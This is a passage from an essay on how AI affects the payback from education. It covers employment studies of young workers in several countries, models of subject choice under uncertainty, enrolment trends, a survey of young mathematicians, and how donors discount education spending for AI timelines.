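Adjusting for degrees halves the gap for young workers, and after all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that something other than AI has hurt graduate jobs, such as the disruption to students' education during the pandemic. The other is that AI is best at what degrees teach, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect. It is hard to tell these explanations apart because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed fifth of occupations. Either would make it harder for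 a new graduate to find a job, but the pandemic's effects should fade as later cohorts graduate, while AI keeps improving.

The study also offers some evidence on the objection that AI replaces what schools teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish *codified* knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from *tacit* knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, only the result for tacit knowledge remained statistically significant.

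How people use AI also seems to matter. The researchers used data on conversations with Claude to separate jobs in which people mainly hand tasks to AI from those in which they mainly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the first kind and was flat or rising in the second, where employment of workers over 40 grew significantly faster. This fits Schultz's argument for people who already have experience, but offers little reassurance to those whose only preparation is a degree.

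Pay has changed much less than employment. Among young people starting new jobs, inflation-adjusted pay showed no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, but the differences were small and appeared at all ages. The pay records exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. Employers tend to avoid cutting wages, so pay could fall later.

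These comparisons are between occupations, not between people with and without degrees, so they don't measure the education premium. Many exposed jobs, such as receptionist and bookkeeper, don't require a degree. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the most exposed have also shrunk, and the gap between them and less exposed occupations extends to workers as old as 30. AI may therefore also be hurting some of the alternatives to college, which would leave the premium higher than the news about graduates suggests.

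The 19% may not apply to the whole country, because ADP's data overrepresent large firms and jobs exposed to AI. In a national census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points, which could have been due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's records over a similar period. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, although changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

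Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. Their lead over other jobs grew by 13 points until mid-2020 and has since shrunk by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took these jobs below their pre-pandemic position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard their results as early signs, not as proof that AI caused the decline.

Another American study, by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, used résumés and job advertisements covering 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, AI World reports. Firms that advertised for people to integrate AI into their work hired far fewer junior workers from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. Workers with mid-tier educational backgrounds were affected more than those above or below them. This finding is about hiring, but if pay followed the same pattern, moving from the bottom tier to the middle would become less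 worthwhile and moving from the middle to the top would become more worthwhile.

### France, Canada and Sweden

In France too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France (October 2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28%, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026).

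But fewer contracts were ending, too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. When fewer people leave, a firm can hire fewer without shrinking, so a French graduate might wait longer for a permanent job even though the number of jobs stayed the same. The results don't measure how much more that job would pay than one the graduate could have had without a degree.

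Canadian data give less reason to blame AI. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Some of the trends they found began before AI was widely used, and they couldn't separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic recovery, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States.

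Hiring in Canada has fallen both in jobs exposed to AI and in less exposed ones, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. A more recent Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada, however, finds that since 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to find work than those in less exposed ones, while the rates at which people lose or leave jobs have stayed similar. Generative AI can't be the whole cause, because the change began before it was widely used.

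*Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) reports that young people in Sweden are finding it harder to get AI-exposed jobs, while employment of older workers is rising. The researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. An economic recovery would therefore ease the shortage of jobs for Swedish graduates, but they may still find that employers prefer experienced workers.

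### A degree begun in 2026

The studies mostly cover people who chose their education before ChatGPT existed. Someone who enrolled in autumn 2026 will look for work in 2030, when different AI systems will be in use, and may have taken different courses. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap in the ADP data has grown by about half a percentage point a month. At that rate, it would more than double by the time this student graduated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such forecast, and the gap could stop growing or grow faster.

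The employment figures can still give a rough idea of how much a bad job market would matter. Suppose the average American degree leads to work exposed to AI, and 19% of the graduates who would have found such work earn no premium. If they catch up after four years, the average payback period rises from about 7 years to just under 8. If they never catch up, it rises to about 8.5 years. If the shortfall doubles to 38% and is permanent, it rises to about 11 years. Someone graduating in 2030 would then need the premium to last until 2041 instead of 2037.

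These figures may be too pessimistic, because some of the young people missing from exposed jobs have probably found other graduate work, such as nursing. They could also be too optimistic, because today's experienced workers gained their tacit knowledge in junior jobs, which firms are now filling less often. A graduate who can't get such a job may never become the experienced worker whom AI makes more productive. In that case, the strong employment of 45-year-olds would be a poor guide to the prospects of today's 18-year-olds.

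To find out whether the premium has fallen, researchers would have to compare young graduates with similar people who didn't go to college, including those without work in both groups. Researchers who looked only at starting salaries could miss a fall in the premium if fewer graduates were getting jobs at those salaries.

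## What to study when the demand for skills is uncertain

The payback period for an average degree doesn't help much in choosing a subject, because AI may end the wage premium for one subject years before another. Even the high returns on engineering, computing and business degrees are calculated from the pay of people who trained before AI could do much of their work.

Some subjects will also raise pay for a more predictable length of time than others. Suppose two one-year courses each cost a year's pay and raise pay by 10%. The raise from the first is certain to last 12 years. The raise from the second is equally likely to last 4 years or 20. Without discounting, both courses recover 120% of their cost on average, but the second has a 50% chance of recovering only 40%. A student who has debts or dislikes risk would choose the first.

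### Students who avoid risk

In *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Palazzo (2026) models what happens when many students think this way. People in the model live for two periods. In the first, they choose one of 14 training paths, which include college subjects such as computer science, apprenticeships in manual trades, and no particular training. In the second, they work in the field they chose and earn whatever it then pays. Their choice also depends on how much they dislike each path, so someone who hates mathematics needs much higher pay to choose engineering.

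Pay in field $j$ is

$$w_j = \ln\alpha + \ln A_j + \theta_j - (1-\alpha)\ln L_j$$

Here $w_j$ is the logarithm of pay, $A_j$ is the field's productivity today, $L_j$ is the share of workers trained in it, and $\alpha$ is 0.65. $\theta_j$ is AI's effect on demand, which nobody knows when students choose a field. The last term lowers pay in a field as more workers train in it.

Students know only the average effect to expect and its variance, $\sigma_j^2$. Because they dislike risk, they value each field as if it guaranteed a wage below the expected one:

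$$\Omega_j = E[w_j] - \frac{\rho}{2}\sigma_j^2$$

The constant $\rho$ measures how much they dislike risk, and Palazzo sets it at 2.

Suppose AI makes a small field riskier, and students dislike the added risk as much as a 10% pay cut. With these values, about 6% fewer people train for the field. Those who still do are mostly the people who like the subject best, and they can expect to earn about 2% more because they are scarcer. That makes up for only about a fifth of the risk. If AI instead raises expected demand for a field by 10%, about 6% more people train for it, and because of this crowding, expected pay rises by only 8%.

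Palazzo applies the model to the United States. He measures AI's expected effect by the change between the ten-year job projections the Bureau of Labor Statistics made in 2021 and those it made in 2024. He measures uncertainty by the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do and the share it does now. An occupation counts as very uncertain if AI could do 80% of its tasks but does only 20%.

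If students ignored risk, manual trades, medicine, business, architecture and engineering would gain workers, and the other paths would lose them. When students consider risk, the result changes most for architecture, the most uncertain field. It then loses 4% of its workers even though AI is expected to raise demand for them, and 7% if students dislike the uncertainty more strongly. Expected pay in every field stays within 6% of its 2022 level.

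A 6% change in pay would matter less to most students than the choice between a well-paid subject and a badly paid one. If graduates' pay fell 6% from 80,000 dollars and other workers' pay stayed the same, the average premium would shrink by about 15%. The average degree would then take just over 8 years to pay for itself instead of about 7, without discounting.

This reassuring result depends on official projections that don't allow for AGI. The projections also changed between 2021 and 2024 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the recovery from the pandemic. The measure of uncertainty has a similar problem, because it counts a field as completely certain if AI already does every task there that today's AI can do, even though next year's AI may be able to do more.

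In the model, scarcity raises pay only because AI doesn't fill the gap when people leave a field. A student who picks an unpopular subject in the hope of a shortage is therefore assuming that employers will still need people to do the work.

### Skills that AI teaches well

Students and schools might also favour subjects that AI makes quicker to learn. Chandar observes that AI can greatly speed up learning, but this shortens the payback period only if the skill still pays afterwards. In *Training for Obsolescence?*, the economist Andrew Peterson argues that the skills AI teaches best may be the ones it devalues at work. For example, AI tutors can make programming easier to learn, while AI assistants take over the routine programming that beginners used to do.

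Peterson compares two planners who divide pupils' time between a routine skill, such as coding, and a less routine one, such as negotiation. The first sees that AI has made coding easier to teach but assumes each skill will keep paying what it pays now. The second also foresees how AI will change pay. As AI improves, the first planner gives coding more time and the second gives it less, so the first planner's mistake grows.

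Suppose an hour of teaching coding or negotiation adds 10 dollars to a pupil's later yearly pay, and AI then makes coding lessons 50% more effective. At today's pay, an hour of coding adds 15 dollars, so the first planner moves lessons from negotiation to coding. If AI halves the pay for coding by the time the pupils start work, that hour adds only 7.50 dollars, less than the 10 dollars from negotiation. If the pay for coding falls by only a quarter, the hour adds 11.25 dollars and the first planner was right. The two skills add the same amount if the pay for coding falls by a third.

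Peterson assumes that the loss of pay outweighs the gain in teaching, so the model can't show that schools are making this mistake. The evidence that the same skills are both easy to teach with AI and easy to replace comes from a small pilot survey and a language model's ranking. Peterson surveyed twenty educators, chosen for convenience, who each rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills. They gave at most 160 ratings across 90 skills, or fewer than two per skill on average. Peterson had a language model rank skills by how easily AI could replace them over the next five to ten years.

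The two rankings had a correlation of 0.377. When educators rated one of two skills higher for AI teaching, the language model also ranked that skill as easier to replace about 69% of the time, ignoring ties. Skills with set procedures and checkable answers tended to score high on both. The pattern is plausible, but the survey compares a few educators' opinions with a language model's ranking, and neither measures how much pupils learned or what workers earned. Peterson calls the evidence suggestive and uses it only to motivate the paper's model.

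Schools could also become worse at developing persistence, which neither planner's pay figures include. Pupils may develop it by struggling with hard problems, and AI tutors remove some of that struggle. The educators rated AI as less useful for teaching qualities like persistence than for teaching other skills.

### Whether anyone can pick future-proof skills

A common answer is to study whatever AI can't do. Angelo (2026), in *Is a college degree still worth it?*, reports the views of Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist known for estimating in 2013 that automation could threaten nearly half of American jobs. Frey thinks a degree is still worthwhile because it teaches people to handle complex social situations, be creative and cope with surroundings that keep changing. He says social skills have become more valuable over the past decade, while mathematical skills have become less so.

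On creativity, he argues that AI learns from what people already know. He says a language model in 1900 would have predicted that people would never fly, because no bird heavier than 30 pounds can get off the ground.

In *Education*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the economist Daniel Susskind (2026) argues that trying to pick "future-proof" skills is unlikely to work. Nobody knows which jobs people will do or which skills employers will want, so nobody can say which skills will stay out of AI's reach.

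Recent events in mathematics support Susskind's view. Frey's comments first appeared in January 2026. By November, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would seem to require creativity. A month earlier, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would solve it together in about 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). If one of the world's best mathematicians could be so wrong about his own subject, a school careers adviser is unlikely to make better forecasts across all subjects.

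Some of Frey's suggestions could hold up even if others fail. An AI that proves theorems may still be a poor replacement for someone who calms angry customers in person. The ability to cope with change, which is close to what Schultz thought schooling was for, would keep its value whichever jobs survived. But a skill that AI lacks won't necessarily pay well. If every student took the same advice, crowding would lower the pay, as in Palazzo's model.

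Susskind expects the main problem in the medium term to be that jobs exist but the people who want them can't get them, and he thinks more education is still one of the best responses. Schools would have to change what they teach, how they teach it and at what age. Education would do little good if there were not enough jobs for everyone.

In *What Should My Children Do?*, published the same year, Susskind recommends preparing children for an unknown future instead of trying to protect them from it. He wants schools to teach the use of AI, put more effort into literacy, numeracy and social skills, and train children's attention. Most of these skills help a person learn other things. Demombynes's finding that adaptable people are nearly always good at reading and mathematics fits this advice.

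### Broad and specialised courses

If nobody can tell which skills will last, a broad education seems safer than a narrow one. Goldberg recommends a broad education for that reason. But a specialised course may pay more while its skill is in demand, so the choice depends on how much more it pays and how long the extra pay is likely to last.

Suppose two one-year courses cost the same. The broad one raises pay by 10%, with a 5% chance each year that this premium ends. The premium from the specialised one has a 10% chance of ending each year. With a 3% discount rate and a 40-year career, the specialised course has to raise pay by nearly 16% to be worth as much.

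A short AI timeline weakens the case for breadth. Suppose there is also a 20% chance each year that AI ends every premium at once, so the median date is about three years away. The specialised course then has to raise pay by only 11.5% to match the broad one, because the broad skill has little time to outlast the specialised one. Neither course would come close to covering its cost, so the choice between them matters mainly to someone who will study anyway or whose course is very cheap.

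Combining two subjects is another way to spread the risk. If each subject's premium has a 5% chance of ending each year, each has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 84%. But a single advance in AI could end both, as it might for accounting and bookkeeping, and the second subject would then add no protection. Translation and nursing would be a safer pair. A student who combines any two subjects would also learn less of each, and might not be good enough at either to get a job.

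Peterson suggests that AI might raise the value of knowing a subject's basics, because people need them to use AI well. It might also leave room for experts while lowering pay for people in between, a level Peterson calls a "substitution trap". A biologist who knows enough code to direct an AI and check its work might gain, as might an outstanding software engineer, but someone who spent three years becoming a competent programmer might not. On this view, a student could sensibly study one subject in depth and the basics of several others, and avoid stopping halfway in a subject where AI is strong.

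A narrow course can lead to a varied job. Medical students spend years on one subject, but doctors examine patients, break bad news and take legal responsibility for decisions. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, this mix of tasks protects pay until AI can do all of them. A general business degree, by contrast, could lead to a job that consists mostly of writing reports.

### Enrolment by subject

American students are quickly moving away from computing, but few are giving up on college. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that total enrolment is 0.2% higher than in autumn 2025, with much larger changes in computing and health subjects.

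| Change from autumn 2025 to autumn 2026 | Computing | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates at four-year colleges | −12.4% | +6.2% |
| Undergraduates at two-year colleges | −12.3% | +4.3% |
| Graduate students | −10.4% | +2.0% |

The fall in computing began earlier. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a long boom turning to bust. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, the number of computer science undergraduates rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in a year to 555. MarketWatch reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in their final year but only 34 in the year below.

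Graduate study is also shrinking. The number of students starting full-time graduate courses in science, engineering and health fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025, according to National Science Foundation figures reported in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026). In autumn 2026, enrolment in master's courses of all kinds was down 3.7%, while doctoral enrolment was down 0.5%. If short AI timelines were the main reason, one might expect doctoral enrolment to fall more, since doctorates take longer.

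The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names high costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students as causes, along with uncertainty about AI in technology fields. Loan limits for graduate students can't explain why computing lost undergraduates while health gained them. AI is a likely reason for that difference, but the figures don't separate its effect from those of other causes, such as a weak market for technology jobs.

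Students who are turning away from computing may be overreacting. Economists have long described "cobweb" cycles, in which high pay draws people into a subject, they graduate into a glut, and the next students stay away until there is a shortage. If today's fall in computing enrolment eventually reduced the number of computing workers by 12.4%, their pay would rise by nearly 5% under Palazzo's pay equation, if demand for them stayed the same. A 6.2% increase in the number of health workers would lower their pay by about 2%. Both effects are small compared with the effect AI could have on demand, so students have little reason to leave computing, or to stay in it, just because others are leaving.

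*AI and Early Careers* (2026), by the careers service Prospects and the Institute of Student Employers, reports that many young people in Britain are at least considering a change of plans because of AI, but that most employers expect entry-level hiring to stay stable for three years. A student starting a three-year degree would graduate around the time that forecast ends.

### Young mathematicians

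Mathematics is the clearest case of AI overtaking a skill while people are still training in it. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, doctoral students at MIT, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. Of the respondents, 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics and 9% thought they had become more likely to, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. About 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

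Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76% of respondents expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could lead to a permanent academic job. Because of AI, 81% had considered changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to do so and 56% were undecided.

People chose whether to take part, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues say that the sample isn't representative. The question about staying in mathematics also recorded only the direction of the change, so someone whose chance of staying had fallen from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had given up. But people answered before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, and the proof may have made the mood worse.

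These researchers doubt they will find jobs in academic mathematics, which is a narrower worry than whether their education will pay. A mathematician can work in finance or software instead, although AI is advancing there too. Academic posts are especially at risk because universities hire largely on published results, which AI can now produce cheaply. One respondent, quoted by DeepTech, compared the $40,000 annual cost of employing a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI use for a professor.

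Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both of MIT's mathematics department, think the profession can adapt. In *Mathematics of the Future*, they expect mathematicians to spend more of their time interpreting and explaining what AI finds and deciding what is worth pursuing. They want universities to judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less by papers alone.

DeepTech reports that more than half of the younger mathematicians surveyed said they would leave if the only work left was digesting and explaining AI's proofs. Respondents said they chose mathematics mainly to understand a field deeply and to create or enjoy beauty, more than to solve problems. Some also doubted that anyone would pay many young researchers to explain proofs AI had already found, and expected AI to take over the explaining too.

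## Public and charitable spending on education

A student choosing a degree expects to use it within a few years, but governments and donors also pay to teach young children, and AI may change what skills are worth long before those children start work. A child who is five in 2026 will finish school around 2039, or start work around 2044 after university. By contrast, an adult who takes a short course this winter could earn more by spring.

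### Delay by age

The table shows how this delay adds to the threat from AI. It assumes that each kind of education would raise yearly pay by the same amount from the first year of work until retirement, and that AI has a constant yearly chance of ending the extra pay. Each percentage is the value of the extra pay that a funder can expect, as a share of its value if AI never ended it. The discount rate is 3%. The adult has 25 more years of work and everyone else has 40.

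| Learner | Extra pay starts | 5% yearly chance (median cut-off about 2040) | 10% yearly chance (median about 2033) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 40 on a short course | 2027 | 62% | 43% |
| Student about to graduate | 2027 | 52% | 33% |
| Pupil of 15, leaving school at 18 | 2030 | 45% | 24% |
| Pupil of 11, leaving school at 18 | 2034 | 36% | 16% |
| Child of 5, leaving school at 18 | 2039 | 28% | 9% |
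| Child of 5, going on to university | 2044 | 22% | 6% |

These percentages don't show which courses give the best value for money. A cheap reading programme could lose three quarters of its value and still do more good per dollar than an expensive retraining scheme that barely raises pay. The economist James Heckman has long argued for spending early, because early skills make later ones easier to learn. Someone who can't read at ten will get little from any short course at twenty.

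A government can also fund a child's education in stages. It has to decide now whether to teach a five-year-old to read, but it can leave the decision about a university place until the late 2030s, when it will know much more about AI.

Evidence from poor countries suggests that the benefits of schooling can take years to appear after it ends. *Gatekept*, a 2026 essay on why a leading charity evaluator doesn't fund education, describes a randomised trial of secondary school scholarships in Ghana. Eleven years after the students started, the scholarships had raised their incomes by only 2.5%. After 15 years the gain was 11%, though the plausible range runs from a 1% loss to a 23% gain. On the same schedule, students who started in 2027 would see most of the benefit after 2038.

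### Fast and slow giving

In 2022 Tristan Cook proposed a model of how donors should account for AGI when choosing between projects. It distinguishes *fast* projects, such as pain relief, whose benefits come at once and then stop, from *slow* projects, whose benefits continue for years. Cook includes education among the slow projects because it raises a person's later earnings.

In the model, a donor's fund grows with interest and shrinks as the donor spends it. Fast projects produce a benefit in the year they're funded, while slow projects add to a stock of lasting benefits, such as the skills of everyone the donor has helped to educate. Part of that stock wears off each year. Doubling a year's spending on either kind of project less than doubles the benefit. The model multiplies each year's benefits by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then and adds up the results, assuming that slow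 projects do no further good after AGI. It also allows for the chance that the donor gets a year's warning of AGI and spends everything left on fast projects.

In both of Cook's examples, the best fast project does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much in the long run. The fund grows by 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the donor has a 50% chance of getting a year's warning of AGI. In the first example, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. In the second, those dates are 2030 and 2040, and the donor spends more on fast projects. Even in the first example, the donor spends some money on fast projects, partly because they have already paid for the best slow ones.

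A rough calculation suggests that fast projects would do more good than slow ones only if the median date for AGI were less than about four years away. On Cook's figures, a slow project that does 1 unit of good in its first year does 20 units in total, and a fast project does 5. The slow project's total matches what its benefits would add up to if they faded by 5% a year. A further 16% chance each year that AGI ends those benefits would cut the total to 5, and that chance puts the median date for AGI about four years away. With a longer timeline, a donor should move some money to fast projects but still fund the best slow ones.

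Schooling is more exposed to AGI than Cook's model suggests, because the slow projects in the model do some good from the first year, while a primary school pupil earns nothing for about a decade. Cook also warned that the model is sensitive to its inputs and is meant as an illustration, not a guide to spending.

One commenter thought it would be almost a parody for a donor who became convinced that AGI was near to respond by buying quick benefits, rather than trying to prepare for AGI or influence how it goes. Cook agreed this was fair, but expected buying quick benefits to become more acceptable as AGI approached, and pointed to the large sums already earmarked for causes such as global health. The objection is strongest for donors who can spend on anything. It applies less to an education ministry, which can't move its budget to AI safety but can choose between nursery places and adult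 courses.

*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* disputes the claim that AI will make other charitable work pointless, but not the claim that work on AI matters more. Even if AI solved a problem in five years, it argues, people would have had five years of benefits from earlier efforts. A commenter proposed a milder claim, that AI cuts the value of other work by 50% to 90%. The reply was that no single percentage fits every project, because AI will make some problems worse and work on them more valuable. Another commenter noted that mosquito nets last only about three years, so AI timelines hardly affect the case for buying them. AI timelines matter more to the case for funding a primary school, because its benefits take longer to arrive.

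### GiveWell's discount rate

A donor can also allow for AGI by raising the discount rate. GiveWell (2020), the charity evaluator discussed in *Gatekept*, chose to discount later gains in income by 4% a year. Of this, 1.7 percentage points are included because people are expected to be richer later and need extra money less, and 0.9 points cover benefits that build on themselves over time, such as better nutrition. The other 1.4 points allow for events that would prevent the expected benefits, including "major changes in economic structure".

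Later in 2022, a critic argued that AI alone should add more than 1.4% to the discount rate. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had just given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, equivalent to a 3.8% chance each year. A survey of 738 experts had a median date of 2059, or 1.9% a year. GiveWell values deworming charities largely for raising children's later incomes. Raising the discount rate to 5% would cut their estimated cost-effectiveness by 19%, and raising it to 7% would cut it by about 45%. The critic's argument still applies to current forecasts, since the expert panel's dates imply about a 2% chance each year and Erdil's median of 2040 implies about 5%.

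Commenters replied that transformative AI might not affect the poorest countries much until years after it arrived. They also thought saving a life could become more valuable if AI went well, since the person might live longer and better. GiveWell doesn't discount the value of saving lives, so a higher discount rate would move money from projects that raise later incomes to projects that prevent deaths.

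Reviewers have recommended little change so far. Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* tentatively recommends keeping the 1.4%. It would raise the 1.7% for growing incomes to 2.0%, bringing the total to 4.3%. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) also reaches 4.3%, but notes "enormous uncertainty" about the figures.

GiveWell's main reason for not funding education is that the evidence linking learning to income is weak. According to *Gatekept*, GiveWell gives no value to higher test scores. By contrast, Founders Pledge's *Education: Evidence and Recommendations* combines five lines of research and estimates that income rises by about 19% for each standard deviation increase in test scores, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to the top sixth. Even after discounting heavily for doubts about the evidence, it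 finds the best education programmes about as cost-effective as the charities it rates most highly.

*Gatekept* assesses structured pedagogy, which gives teachers scripted lesson plans, training and coaching, using a discounted estimate that income rises 3.3% per standard deviation of test scores. It estimates that the programmes are 4 to 13 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell currently funds projects that reach 6 times. These estimates assume that the higher income lasts 40 years. If AI had a 5% chance each year of ending the gain, and the pupils started work in seven years, the range would fall to about 1.5 to 5 times. Counting only income gains, every programme in that range would miss GiveWell's bar. The AI timeline therefore matters about as much to the funding decision as the dispute over test scores does.

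### Donors in 2026

Some large donors now mention AI timelines when they explain their spending. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains why the American funder raised its commitment from $175 million to $1 billion. Mainly, it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, so it wanted to pay for the best projects now and help charities grow. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for aid, which favours spending a fixed budget sooner. In November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced a further increase and called the reasoning "largely the same".

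Donors can spend sooner without choosing projects that bring benefits sooner. A donor could spend a whole fund this year on nursery schools and wait until the 2040s for the children to earn more. The grants that Coefficient Giving and Reid give as examples, however, pay for vaccines, fortified flour, mosquito nets and contraceptives. Most of these start protecting people within months, but GiveWell would have favoured them over schools even without an AI forecast.

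Donors are still working out how to allow for AI more generally. In June 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (Mousa, 2026) set aside 10 to 30 million dollars for research and projects on global health in a world transformed by AI. One of its example projects is a study of how cost-effectiveness calculations should change, which might include very different weights on health relative to income. Where the case for education depends on pay, more weight on health would weaken it and more weight on income would strengthen it.

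Other donors are still expanding early education, which serves the children who will wait longest before they earn anything. The Life You Can Save's *Education sector report* lists early childhood and pre-primary education among the organisation's areas for growth through 2028, provided the organisation finds programmes with good enough evidence.

### Cut-off dates in poor countries

AI could take longer to end the education premium in poor countries. *Gatekept* reports that only about 10% of workers there have highly skilled jobs, compared with about 45% in rich countries. Many of the others farm, trade or build, and cheap labour gives employers less reason to buy machines. Pupils also start work younger, so a ten-year-old who will leave school at 16 will be working years before an American ten-year-old who will go to university.

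But the office jobs that reward schooling most may disappear early. Coefficient Giving describes a scenario in which rich countries use AI to automate the call centre and software work they now send abroad, removing a step in the usual path of development. A country could then have a late cut-off date for basic literacy but an early one for courses that prepare people for this work. A donor who uses one AI timeline for all schooling in that country would undervalue basic literacy or overvalue those courses.

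The World Bank's latest World Development Report calls AI "a rare path to prosperity" for developing economies, according to the Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper* (2026). If farmers and small traders can use AI to get advice they could not afford before, the ability to read and judge that advice may become more valuable. AI would then complement basic schooling for some years, as new seeds and fertilisers did in Schultz's account of farming.

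### Signalling and the social return

Governments have reason to doubt the returns on education even apart from AI. In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that most of the education premium, perhaps 80%, comes from signalling. Students forget most of what they learn and rarely use it at work, yet employers pay for the degree. The final year, which brings the diploma, raises pay far more than earlier years do, although students don't learn far more then. Caplan concluded that a degree can be a good investment for a student but a poor one for the country, and that governments should spend much less on education.

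His critics answer that people who finish a degree may differ from those who drop out, which would explain some of the jump in pay for the final year. They also doubt that employers would keep paying for a signal after seeing a person's work. *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2022) used this second point to measure signalling. It compared how Norwegian reforms that made pupils stay at school longer affected pay early and late in careers. Employers know little about new workers and may reward a signal, but the pay of experienced workers should reflect what they can do. The private return to a year of schooling was 7.2% and the social return 5%, so signalling made up about 30% of what the pupil gained.

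Society's payback period depends heavily on whether signalling accounts for 30% or 80% of the premium. A student with an average American degree recovers its cost of 180,000 dollars in about 7 years, without discounting. Society recovers the same amount after about 10 years of that graduate's work if 30% of the premium is signalling, and after about 30 years if 80% is. For society to break even on someone graduating in 2030, the premium would have to last until about 2040 in the first case and 2060 in the second. These figures leave out public subsidies, which would lengthen society's payback period, and benefits to other people, which would shorten it.

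If the graduate wage premium ends early, signalling also accounts for a larger share of graduates' gains. If a signal raises wages mostly in the first years of a career, before employers know the worker, then someone whose premium ends after five years has received most of the gain from signalling but only a little of the gain from real skills. Short timelines therefore reduce the social return to education by more than the private return.

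Schooling can enrich one person at another's expense even if it teaches useful skills. *Gatekept* attributes about half of the income gain in the Ghanaian trial to scholarship students winning government jobs. These jobs generally pay more than the market wage, and their number doesn't grow when more people qualify, so each job a scholarship student won was one that another applicant lost. The students' income rose by 11%, but perhaps only half of that was a gain for Ghana as a whole. Korinek expects that once AI can replace workers, government employees will keep their jobs longer than employees of competitive firms. If so, the premium for schooling may last longest in government jobs, where it adds least to the country's income.

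*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (Kuhle, 2026) generalises this to a race for rank. In the model, workers are paid partly for what they produce and partly for beating others to a limited pool of profits, such as those of a dominant technology company. If 60% of the reward for extra skill comes from production, schooling that adds 1,000 dollars to one person's pay adds 600 to the economy and takes 400 from everyone else. Each student decides based on the full 1,000 dollars, so students as a group study too much. If AI concentrated profits in fewer companies, the race would intensify and the social return would fall further below the private one.

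The social return can also exceed the private one. In Ghana, the children of women who had received scholarships were 45% less likely to die before the age of three, although this result could be due to chance. The children also did significantly better on tests of cognitive development at ages five and seven. A calculation based on the women's pay does not include these gains.

The private return is uncertain too. *Gatekept* reports a review by Clark and Nielsen (2026) of 53 papers on compulsory schooling, which found that each year of school raised pay by an average of 8.5%. After they adjusted for journals' preference for positive results, the gain fell to between 0% and 3%. Other economists objected to the method, and *Gatekept* now puts the figure at about 4% to 6%. Without discounting, a year of study that costs a year's pay takes 20 years to repay at a 5% return, compared with 10 years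 at 10%.

### Cheaper learning

AI could shorten the payback period by making education cheaper, even as it threatens the wage premium from education. Donors are funding this, with the Gates Foundation committing at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for teachers, health workers and farmers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

Three randomised trials reported in 2026 reached very different results:

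| Trial | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June) | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor, led by teachers | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
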